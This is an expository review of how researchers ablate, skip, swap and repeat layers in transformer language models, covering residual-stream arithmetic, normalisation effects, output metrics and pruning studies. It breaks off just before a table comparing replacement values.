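# Residual-stream ablation and layer skipping in transformers: methods and the measurement of off-distribution effects

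## What it means to remove a layer from a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It has a stack of layers between input and output that share one design but have different learned weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers often switch off part of this stack in a trained model and look at what happens to the output. They do this to locate a function (such as finding which layers matter for recalling a fact), to test a causal claim (such as whether a component copies a name), or to reduce computation by removing layers the model can do without.

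Ablation means replacing a component's output, while the model runs, with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. Layer skipping is the crudest form, in which the data bypasses a layer entirely. A network can keep working after this because of how its layers connect.

### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and each layer then adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum at each position the residual stream. They say a layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding its result, so a write is the vector that a layer or component adds. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

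Each layer contains two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Most current models are "pre-norm", which means that they normalise the input to each sublayer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write such a layer as

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

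$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$, $a_l$ is the attention write and $m_l$ the MLP write. The layer's whole write is $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the recursion, which (with layers numbered from 0) gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} (a_k + m_k).$$

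The model then normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Setting $a_l$ and $m_l$ to zero reduces the equations to $h_{l+1} = h_l$, so the next layer receives the earlier layers' accumulated output unchanged. In a stack without skip connections, zeroing a layer's output would pass a vector of zeros to the next layer. The original transformer used the "post-norm" form, $\mathrm{Norm}(f(x) + x)$, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes alongside the pre-norm form. Post-norm also normalises the skip path, so zeroing $f$ gives $\mathrm{Norm}(x)$ rather than $x$.

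The unrolled sum can be misleading because each layer's write depends on the writes before it. If layer 5 is skipped, every later layer computes on a changed stream, so the final vector differs from the original by more than the missing term.

In some recent models, zeroing a layer's write is not equivalent to copying the residual stream forward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times the usual width, with a learned matrix that mixes it between layers. Zeroing a layer's write preserves this mixing, while copying the stream forward skips it. According to *GHC* (2026), several large models have adopted a simpler variant with parallel streams in which the matrix is the identity. The two operations are equivalent in that variant. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which ablates individual streams, points out that most interpretability methods assume there is only one stream.

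### Four places to intervene

The smallest ablation removes one component's write from the residual-stream sum. The component can be an attention sublayer, an MLP, or a single attention head. A head can be removed separately because the attention write is itself a sum over heads that run in parallel, as Elhage and colleagues show by splitting the attention output matrix into one block per head. The ablation removes whatever the component computed from this input, but the information the component read stays in the stream, because reading does not change the stream. Removing a single head also leaves the other heads in its layer in place.

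Code that ablates an attention head has to zero the head's channels before the output projection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the natural mistake of zeroing a block of channels in the attention module's final output instead. The projection has already mixed all the heads by that point, so zeroing the block removes part of every head's output without fully removing any head.

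Removing a write can also leave information in the stream that the intact model would have erased, so later layers receive it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase information by reading part of the stream and adding its negative. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's write and the stream it is added to. The similarity was mostly negative through much of the first half of the network, which suggests erasure, and turned positive around the middle. They warn that if a write adds a new feature while also erasing or strengthening an existing one, this measure does not show the new feature.

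Skipping a whole layer $s$ means setting $h_{s+1} := h_s$, usually at every position. This removes the layer's attention write $a_s$, which carries information from other tokens, and its MLP write, but keeps everything earlier layers wrote. If only the attention write is zeroed, the MLP still runs, but on an input that lacks $a_s$. Csordás and colleagues also skip a layer only up to a chosen position and then examine later positions, which separates the layer's contribution to the current prediction from its effect on future ones.

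Overwriting the entire stream at one token position is far more destructive, because it erases the embedding and everything earlier layers wrote there. Only the information that earlier attention layers have already copied to other positions survives. The operation is therefore suited to testing when the model stops needing a token's stream. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's stream with an average stream, at each depth in turn, and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic question in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network and very little after that. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also averages activations at chosen positions, to test whether error detection needs them.

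The gentlest of the four takes out a single direction. For a unit vector $w$,

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w, \qquad \alpha \in [0,1],$$

and at $\alpha = 1$ the stream has no component along $w$ while all perpendicular directions keep their values. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) takes $w$ from a probe, a linear classifier trained to read some property off the activations, and removes random directions for comparison. That experiment passes the edited vectors straight to the output step without re-running the transformer. In an ordinary run, later layers can write along $w$ again. Other directions may carry the same information too: Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which controls whether a model refuses a request need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

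### Normalisation

No sublayer in a pre-norm model receives the stream as it is. Normalisation comes first, in one of two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$; RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, only divides by the root mean square:

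$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\mathrm{RMS}(z)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Since $\mathrm{RMS}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{RMS}(z)$ for positive $c$, multiplying the input by a positive constant doesn't change the output. Normalization gives every vector length $\sqrt d$ before the learned gains are applied.

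A two-dimensional stream shows how RMSNorm changes the effect of an ablation. Suppose all gains are 1, the embedding is $(1, 1)$ and layer 1 writes $(0, 6)$. The stream is then $(1, 7)$, its root mean square is 5, and layer 2 receives $(0.2, 1.4)$. Removing layer 1's write leaves a stream of $(1, 1)$, whose root mean square is 1, so layer 2 receives $(1, 1)$. The stream's length drops from about 7.1 to 1.4, and its direction turns by 37 degrees. Layer 1 never wrote to the first coordinate, but removing its write makes the value that layer 2 receives there five times as large, because RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector.

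Normalisation can also delay the effect of removing a layer. Suppose layer 1 had written $(6, 6)$ instead. The stream is then $(7, 7)$ with the write and $(1, 1)$ without it. These differ only in length, so both normalise to $(1, 1)$ and layer 2 computes the same write in either case. If that write is $(1, -1)$, the intact stream becomes $(8, 6)$ and the ablated one $(2, 0)$. These also differ in direction, so after normalisation layer 3 receives $(1.13, 0.85)$ in the intact model and $(1.41, 0)$ in the ablated one.

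Interpretability papers often leave normalisation out of their equations, usually on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it amounts to a linear map and one scalar that reweights all contributions equally. This argument, which Barez and colleagues repeat, holds within a single run but not for an ablation, which compares two runs with different scalars.

The differences are smaller in real models than in the toy example. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating one head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, which by itself scales up every remaining contribution to the logits by about the same amount. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grows rapidly with depth while the layers' writes grow more slowly. Except for the last few layers, a layer in the second half therefore adds a much smaller fraction of the stream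 than one in the first half.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

An ablated model's output can change for two reasons. The later layers may lack information that the removed write carried. Or they may receive an input unlike any in training, which can make the output wrong even if the missing information was irrelevant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also covers a milder case, where the replacement value makes the model process the input as though it were a different, ordinary input.

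An activation is off-distribution if the unmodified model would rarely or never produce it on a stated reference distribution of inputs. Sometimes the architecture alone shows that a value is off-distribution. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes Peri-LN, a design that normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input. If the output normalisation is an RMSNorm, every write has a length well above zero, so the sublayer essentially cannot output zero. More often, the problem is the combination of activations. If a head's write is replaced with its write from another prompt, the model does produce the new write on its own, but the sum of that write and everything the model computed for the current prompt may be off-distribution.

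Removing a layer deprives later layers of its computation and also gives them off-distribution input, and these two effects can't be told apart from the output alone. When Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted the first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the predictions became close to uninformative. They attribute this to both effects, since the rest of the network has no access to the immediate context and is off-distribution.

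Li and Janson estimated how much of an ablation's effect comes from something other than lost information. Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes the same information, so if one constant raises the loss more than another, lost information cannot explain the difference. They searched for the constant that raises the loss least and compared it with the usual choices in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss increase that zeroing caused, and 33.0% of the increase from substituting the component's average. On this task, then, roughly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect was something other than lost information. The proportion could be very different for other tasks and models, but this result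 makes it hard to treat a raw zero-ablation score as a measure of what a component contributes.

A small effect is also ambiguous, because the component may be unnecessary or later components may have compensated for its removal, which researchers call self-repair.

### Measuring the change in the output

Five measures recur in this literature.

- KL divergence compares the original next-token distribution $p$ with the altered one $q$, as $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero only if the two are identical.
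- Logit difference is the score of one candidate answer minus the score of another, here "John" minus "Mary". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
- Loss is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next, averaged over a text.
- Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.
- Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the original and the altered model have the same most probable token.

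Different measures of the same ablation's effect can disagree. Suppose the original model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and A is the correct token. The top token is still A. The logit difference between A and B rises from 0.69 to 0.92, as if the ablation had helped, but this measure does not include C, whose probability has tripled. Loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69 and perplexity from 1.67 to 2, and the KL divergence is 0.12.

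The best measure depends on the purpose. The logit difference is attractive for locating a function because it isolates one decision, though the example shows what it can miss. Testing a causal claim requires a comparison as well as a measure. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much zeroing each one changed log probability. It used log probability because right-or-wrong accuracy loses information near its floor and ceiling. The top five heads, chosen on one half of the data, had a larger effect on the other half than random heads or heads matched by layer. It was much less clear whether those heads were specific to the task.

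Researchers who remove layers to reduce computation mostly want the model to keep predicting text well. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) uses output KL divergence to choose which layers to delete, then evaluates the shortened model by its perplexity on Wikipedia text. An engineer who ships that model without further training can ignore how much of the damage comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar input, because only the total matters. The distinction matters if the engineer plans to train the model further, because later layers can probably adapt to unfamiliar input, but another part of the network has to supply the lost information.

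## Skipping, swapping and replacing whole layers

The first experiments on deleting layers from a trained network predate the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained an image classifier with 54 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input as a transformer layer does. They deleted the blocks one at a time, without retraining, and did the same to the layers of VGG, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. The residual network's error barely changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that also shrink the image, which raised it modestly. They had expected both networks to fail, because a missing layer changes the input of every layer after it.

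Deleting more blocks raised the error gradually, and so did shuffling their order. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the network still got about 80% of images right. Veit and colleagues explained this by counting routes through the network. Write $F_l(h)$ for the whole write that layer $l$ adds when the stream $h$ enters it. Two layers then give

$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big).$$

Residual networks' tolerance to deletion is well supported, and one possible explanation is that they resemble an ensemble, a large group of shallower networks whose outputs add up. Data can pass through each layer or around it, so $n$ layers offer $2^n$ routes, and deleting one layer closes half of them. VGG has only one route, so deleting any layer cuts it. However, the formula for a residual network splits into $2^n$ separate terms only if every $F_l$ is linear. When $F_2$ is nonlinear, the routes that enter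 it interact, because it receives $h + F_1(h)$ as a single input. We therefore can't predict the size of the error from the number of routes left open.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. They measured its loss on the Pile, the text dataset used to train the Pythia models. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other layer barely raised perplexity. They believed that nobody had tried this on a transformer before, although Lad and colleagues cite a similar 2021 experiment on vision transformers.

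Belrose and colleagues favour a different account, iterative inference, in which each layer changes the stream slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. To first order, a layer's write lowers the loss if it points against the loss gradient. In Pythia 6.9B the cosine similarity between write and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The similarities were small, never above 0.05 in magnitude, but far larger than random vectors would give. If this account is right, skipping a layer leaves out one small correction among 32, and the remaining layers still move the stream in a useful direction. Iterative inference doesn't explain why the first layer is so different.

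### The operations and their questions

Skipping is one of several operations on a whole layer. The residual stream after two neighbouring layers depends on the operation as follows.

| Operation | Stream after both layers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| None | $h + F_1(h) + F_2(h + F_1(h))$ | |
| Skip layer 1 | $h + F_2(h)$ | How much does layer 1 add when everything else stays? (marginal contribution) |
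| Swap the layers | $h + F_2(h) + F_1(h + F_2(h))$ | Does the order matter? (commutativity) |
| Copy layer 1's weights into layer 2's slot | $h + F_1(h) + F_1(h + F_1(h))$ | Can layer 1 do layer 2's job? (substitutability) |
| Run both in parallel and average | $h + \tfrac12\,[F_1(h) + F_2(h)]$ | Does layer 2 need to read what layer 1 wrote? |

Two further operations extend these to spans of several layers. Skipping $m$ consecutive layers starting at layer $s$ means setting $h_{s+m} := h_s$, so the next layer receives the residual stream from $m$ layers earlier than usual. Repeating a layer means copying its weights into every layer in a span, to test whether the layers in that span all do the same thing.

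The answers are not interchangeable. Subtracting the skipped stream from the intact one leaves

$$F_1(h) + \big[F_2(h + F_1(h)) - F_2(h)\big],$$

which is the missing write plus the change in layer 2's write now that its input has changed. Subtracting the swapped stream from the intact one leaves

$$\big[F_2(h + F_1(h)) - F_2(h)\big] - \big[F_1(h + F_2(h)) - F_1(h)\big].$$

Subtracting the swapped layers' output from the original output cancels the layers' own writes and leaves only their effects on each other. If neither layer's write depends on the other's, swapping them doesn't change the output. This holds even when both writes are large and necessary, so a harmless swap doesn't show that either layer can be deleted.

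### Deletion and swapping in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32, using one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile. At each layer, they separately tried skipping the layer, which zero-ablates its whole write to the residual stream, and swapping it with the next one. They compared the altered model with the intact one by KL divergence, top-1 agreement and entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the tokens.

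Without fine-tuning, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, measured as top-1 agreement with the intact model. Models with more layers kept more accuracy. GPT-2 lost less accuracy than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which probably makes a network more redundant, and because its layers have fewer parameters, so each deletion removes less. They couldn't separate the effects of these two factors from those of other differences between the model families.

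The 72–95% range doesn't apply to the first layer. Swapping it with the second layer spread predictions thinly over many tokens, as deleting it did. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

Swapping two layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations commute, though they ask for further experiments. The evidence is fairly weak because a swap, unlike a deletion, keeps both layers running, so it could easily do less harm even when the order of the layers matters a lot.

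### The four proposed stages

From the deletion profile and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages.

- Detokenization, in the earliest layers, joins tokens into words and names. Attention there goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
- Feature engineering, up to about halfway, builds properties of the text that probes can read off the stream. A prediction made directly from the stream at this depth is still far from the final one.
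- Prediction ensembling turns those properties into candidates for the next token. "Prediction neurons", whose output weights raise the scores of particular tokens, appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way through.
- Residual sharpening, in the last few layers, removes what would add noise. "Suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons here, and the MLP writes are at their longest.

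The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renamed the last stage "residual calibration". The new name may fit better, since the final layers in Pythia sometimes made the prediction less confident. In a test of the ensembling idea on words ending in "-ing", a probe that read several prediction or suppression neurons together recognised the suffix better than a probe on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's top prediction.

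Less of this follows from deleting layers than it may seem. The deletion profile separates the two ends of the network from the middle, but it can't locate the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, because layers on both sides of it tolerate deletion. The evidence for that boundary comes from the neuron counts and from predictions read off the residual stream at each depth. Both are measured on the intact model, so they avoid the problem of unfamiliar input, but they don't show that the model needs the pattern they describe.

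The deletion evidence matters most for the first layer, where it is ambiguous. Lad and colleagues list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion and swapping as the signature of detokenization, but they also attribute the collapse partly to off-distribution input. A network whose later layers can't process raw embeddings would collapse in the same way, whether or not its first layer combined any tokens. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding. On that description, removing it is closer to corrupting the model's input than to removing a step of its reasoning.

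The swap result suggests the same thing. When the first two layers are swapped, both still run, but the model fails anyway. Layer 2 receives raw embeddings and layer 1 receives layer 2's output, neither of which happened in training. Unfamiliar input can therefore break the model even when no layer is deleted. This doesn't rule out missing information as a cause, because a layer given the wrong input may fail to compute what it normally would. The robustness of the middle layers is just as hard to interpret, since self-repair may hide part of the loss.

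### Repeating a layer is worse than removing it

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested six ways of altering a band of middle layers. They ran the outer layers as normal and widened the band step by step. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. The scores for Llama 2 are medians over five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the intact model's score.

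Repeating the centre layer across the whole band was by far the most harmful change, and quickly reduced the score to chance. Skipping the band was the next most harmful. Running its layers in parallel on the same input and averaging the results did less harm, and running them in reverse order did even less. The least harmful changes were running the layers in random order, with scores averaged over ten shuffles, and looping the parallel version by feeding the average back in several times. None of these changes altered Llama 2's weights, except that repetition copied them between slots. BERT's usual evaluation includes some fine-tuning, so its scores partly reflect adaptation.

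Replacing a band of middle layers with repeats of its centre layer hurts performance much more than skipping the whole band, even though the repeating model still runs the centre layer and the skipping model doesn't. The extra damage must come from what the repeated layer writes to the stream, and Sun and colleagues found direct signs of this when they compared the streams. When they skipped five middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the similarities between streams at different depths followed the same pattern as in the intact model. When they repeated the centre layer instead, the stream drifted further from its earlier states at each pass, and the last layers also behaved differently. They conclude that repetition pushes the stream out of a representation space that the middle layers share.

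They infer that shared space from the high cosine similarity between middle-layer streams and the tolerance to skipping. The inference is reasonable but less secure than it sounds, because each layer adds a small update to a vector with a large norm, so neighbouring streams would be similar even if the layers used the stream in quite different ways. The failure of repetition does rule out the simplest kind of redundancy, in which all the middle layers compute the same function.

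Looping helped the parallel version, and the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the band. Sun and colleagues had predicted that looping would help from the painter analogy, in which a painter of wheels may need to see a car first. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging over $M$ layers shrinks each layer's write to $1/M$ of its size, so it takes about $M$ passes to restore the total. Testing a version that sums the writes instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

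Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell fastest under most of the changes, while scores on commonsense questions depended much less on layer order. In one example, the parallel model set up a shopping problem correctly but then computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. The overall pattern was similar in Mistral 7B, and skipping a given fraction of layers reduced performance by about the same amount in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Pythia 6.9B was more fragile, particularly when the layer order changed.

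### Replacement and interchange

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia turned two of these operations into distances between layers. Let $p$ be the intact model's next-token distribution, $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ the distribution after layer $j$'s weights overwrite layer $i$'s, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ the distribution after the two exchange places. Averaging over a set of prompts,

$$d_{\mathrm{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big\{\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\big\}$$

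$$d_{\mathrm{int}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}).$$

Replacement needs the maximum over two directions because layer 5 may substitute for layer 4 better than layer 4 substitutes for layer 5, whereas interchange has only one direction. In every pair that Garcia tested, the value for interchange was no larger than the value for replacement. This makes sense because replacement removes one layer's computation, while interchange keeps both.

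Garcia measured replacement KL on 100 prompts for all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. It was below 0.05 for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98, including most pairs within layers 3 to 12. Layers 4 and 5 had the lowest KL, at 0.036, while layers 0 and 1 had a KL of 2.60.

Garcia states that every pair involving the first or last layer exceeds 2.0, but also that 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs are below 0.10, with layers 0 and 1 as the only exception. These claims contradict each other for the last two layers, which are an adjacent pair. The table of closest pairs also lists an average over the two directions of about 0.001 beside a maximum of 0.036, but the average of two non-negative numbers must be at least half the larger one, which is 0.018 here. The overall pattern of similar middle layers and distinct ends agrees with the other studies, but the exact values are less reliable.

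The distances are also a poor predictor of how much deleting a layer harms this model. Removing layer 5, from the closest pair, raised perplexity by 5.1%, and removing layer 15, which appears in none of the ten closest pairs, raised it by 5.4%. If distance were a useful predictor, these increases should have differed more, though Garcia interprets their similarity as support for using distance as a predictor.

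The table compares the rise in perplexity in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B after Garcia deleted layers chosen using each distance or at random.

| Layers removed | Qwen3-8B: interchange | Qwen3-8B: replacement | Qwen3-8B: random | Llama 3.1 8B: interchange | Llama 3.1 8B: replacement | Llama 3.1 8B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
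| 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | not given | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

When three layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, choosing them by interchange did a little over a fifth of the damage that choosing by replacement did. On Llama 3.1 8B the two methods tied, although they picked different layers. Garcia connects this difference between the models to the size of their replacement distances. In Llama, 27 of the 31 adjacent pairs had distances below 0.05, so a layer's neighbour could nearly substitute for it, while no pair in Qwen was below 0.10. Mistral 7B provides no further comparison of the two methods, because its replacement results reuse the layers chosen by interchange.

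On Qwen, choosing layers by replacement distance did worse than choosing them at random when one or three layers were deleted. On Llama, both distances did only marginally better than random choice at three layers. Each random result comes from a single draw, so the baseline is noisy, but the comparison is still reason enough not to delete layers based on either distance alone. Deleting three layers from Llama raised perplexity by only 28.3% when the procedure measured the effect of deletion directly and measured it again after each removal.

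Interchange's success on Qwen is still odd, because two layers can commute and both be necessary. Garcia argues that if two layers commute, each one's write hardly depends on the other's. This makes the bracketed term in the expression for a skipped layer small, so deleting one layer doesn't disturb its neighbour. But the deleted layer's own write $F_1(h)$ is still missing, and interchange doesn't measure how much that matters. The argument also needs the two brackets in the swap expression to be small separately, when they could be large and cancel. The success on Qwen is therefore an empirical finding about one model, and Garcia's advice to measure both distances on the model in question is sensible.

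### Single layers and particular skills

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens need no arithmetic, so a layer can have little effect on perplexity and still matter a great deal for a few tasks. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Removing some layers made little difference, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Removing others caused sharp drops on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, and the depth of these layers varied between models and tasks. Performance on summarising news articles stayed mostly stable.

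Errors can build up over long answers, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered both accuracy and the log probability of the correct token, so the loss isn't just a failure to sustain a long chain of reasoning. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many unbalanced parentheses in its code. Without layer 24, Mistral gave valid answers and then kept generating text, which made its output more repetitive but didn't reduce its score.

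The parallel version of Llama 2 also made arithmetic errors, even though all its layers still ran, so such errors alone don't show that Llama does arithmetic in its middle layers. Arithmetic may simply be easy to disturb, because each problem has one right answer and a near miss still counts as wrong. Shrestha and colleagues call single-layer removals "diagnostic rather than predictive", meaning they point to possible failures but don't predict the effect of removing several layers.

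*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a far more uneven profile in SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers. Ablating layer 17 lowered perplexity by 0.6%, while ablating layer 11 raised it by 63,419%. The paper labels layer 11 the "model brain" and layers 8 to 11 the main substrate of reasoning, but the perplexity increase doesn't support those labels. A model whose perplexity rises more than 600-fold has largely stopped predicting text. This shows that later layers can't work without what layer 11 writes to the residual stream, but not what that write is for. Belrose and colleagues noticed that a single early layer of Pythia 12B introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate the stream. A layer like that could be indispensable because later layers depend on the scale it sets, even if it did no reasoning.

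The same profile gives layer 0 an effect of 0.0%, whereas first-layer interventions had catastrophic effects in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. SmolLM2 may be an exception, but an ablation that never reached the layer would also produce an effect of exactly zero, so this figure needs an independent check.

### Removing several layers at once

Increases in loss from removing layers one at a time don't sum to the increase from removing them together. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If the increases in loss had summed, the perplexity ratios would have multiplied, for a rise of about 18%. Removing all three layers raised perplexity by 22.3%. Each removal changes the input to the remaining layers, so the next removal raises the loss more than it would alone.

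Skipping three adjacent layers gives the next layer a stream from three layers too early, while skipping three scattered layers makes three smaller jumps with intact layers between them. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) used this idea in their skipping rule in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. They ranked layers by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output streams and skipped the most similar ones, but never two in a row.

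They were mainly interested in two kinds of language model. An autoregressive model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model starts from a noisy or masked sequence and refines all of it over repeated passes. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B, which is autoregressive, with LLaDA 8B, which was trained as a diffusion model from the start, and Dream 7B, which began as Qwen 2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model.

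With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept an average of 92% of its original score across four mathematics and programming benchmarks. Qwen kept 85% with two layers skipped, 43% with four and about 5% with six. (The paper's introduction gives about 63% for Qwen at two layers, which doesn't match its table.) The base version of Dream did slightly worse than Qwen with two layers skipped and better with more, though still much worse than LLaDA. Skipping six layers removes slightly more of Qwen (21% of its depth) than of LLaDA (19%), but that difference is much too small to explain the gap.

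Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion training, which they say makes early layers redundant. Consistent with this, LLaDA's early layers change the direction of the residual stream very little. But LLaDA is the only model here trained by diffusion from the start, and it differs from Qwen in many other ways, including its training data. It also revisits the whole sequence many times as it generates text, so a later pass might correct an earlier mistake, whereas Qwen has to build on the tokens it has already produced.

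Goel and colleagues tested the spacing rule only on LLaDA. With eight layers skipped, allowing adjacent layers to be skipped cut the share of its original score that LLaDA kept from 94% to 40% on GSM8K, and from 60% to 8% on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. They call consecutive skipping catastrophic. With six layers skipped, allowing adjacent ones made no real difference on GSM8K (95% against 94%) and a moderate difference on HumanEval (70% against 83%). Skipping six evenly spaced layers without regard to similarity did worse than either, at 87% and 55%. Up to six layers, then, the choice of layers mattered more than the gaps between them, and spacing had a decisive effect only at eight.

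Garcia found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. Removing three layers from one region (15, 17 and 20) raised perplexity by 10.2%, compared with 15.3% for three that were further apart (17, 21 and 26). Removing five layers, including a run of four neighbours, raised it by 45.4%, compared with 55.1% for a spread-out set. In GPT-2 Medium, however, spacing helped when five layers were removed. The studies are hard to reconcile because they use different models and measures, and because changing the spacing also changes which layers are removed. The spread-out sets on Qwen3-8B included layers as late as 26, 28 and 30, close to the region where the layers chosen for replacement had hurt performance, so they may have done worse because of those layers rather than the distance between them.

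## Choosing the value that replaces a removed output

Skipping a layer always replaces its output with zero. A single head or MLP's output can be replaced with many other values, and the choice can change the measured effect about tenfold. $A(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's prediction on $x$ when $a$ replaces that output. $X$ and $X'$ are independent random inputs from the reference distribution.

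| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Data needed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | None | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Outputs on a reference dataset | How much does the output's variation around its average matter? |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | A random second input for each run | What happens if the component responds to some other input? |
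| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | A matched input $\pi(x)$ for every $x$ | Does the component carry the feature that differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$? |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(\pi(X'))]$ | Outputs on many matched inputs | What does the output add to its average on inputs without the feature? |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x)+Z,\ Z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2\Sigma)$ | The variance of each activation | How accurate does the output have to be? |
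| Peak | $y_{k^*}+\epsilon/2$ for each neuron | A histogram for each neuron | What happens if every neuron takes its most common value? |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),M(X))$ | A dataset and gradient descent | How well can the model do with no information from this component about the input? |

In the noise formula, $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of variances and $s$ sets the strength. In the peak formula, $y_{k^*}$ is the lower edge of the fullest histogram bin and $\epsilon$ is the bin width. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ in the last row compares the altered model's prediction with the intact model's, usually by KL divergence. The loss gap is the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over inputs, and it is zero for the intact model.

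### How the value alone changes the damage

Suppose a component writes a value $a$ that is 9 or 11 equally often, and the next unit computes $2(a-10)$. The unit's normal output is −2 or 2. The table shows the average squared error for four replacements.

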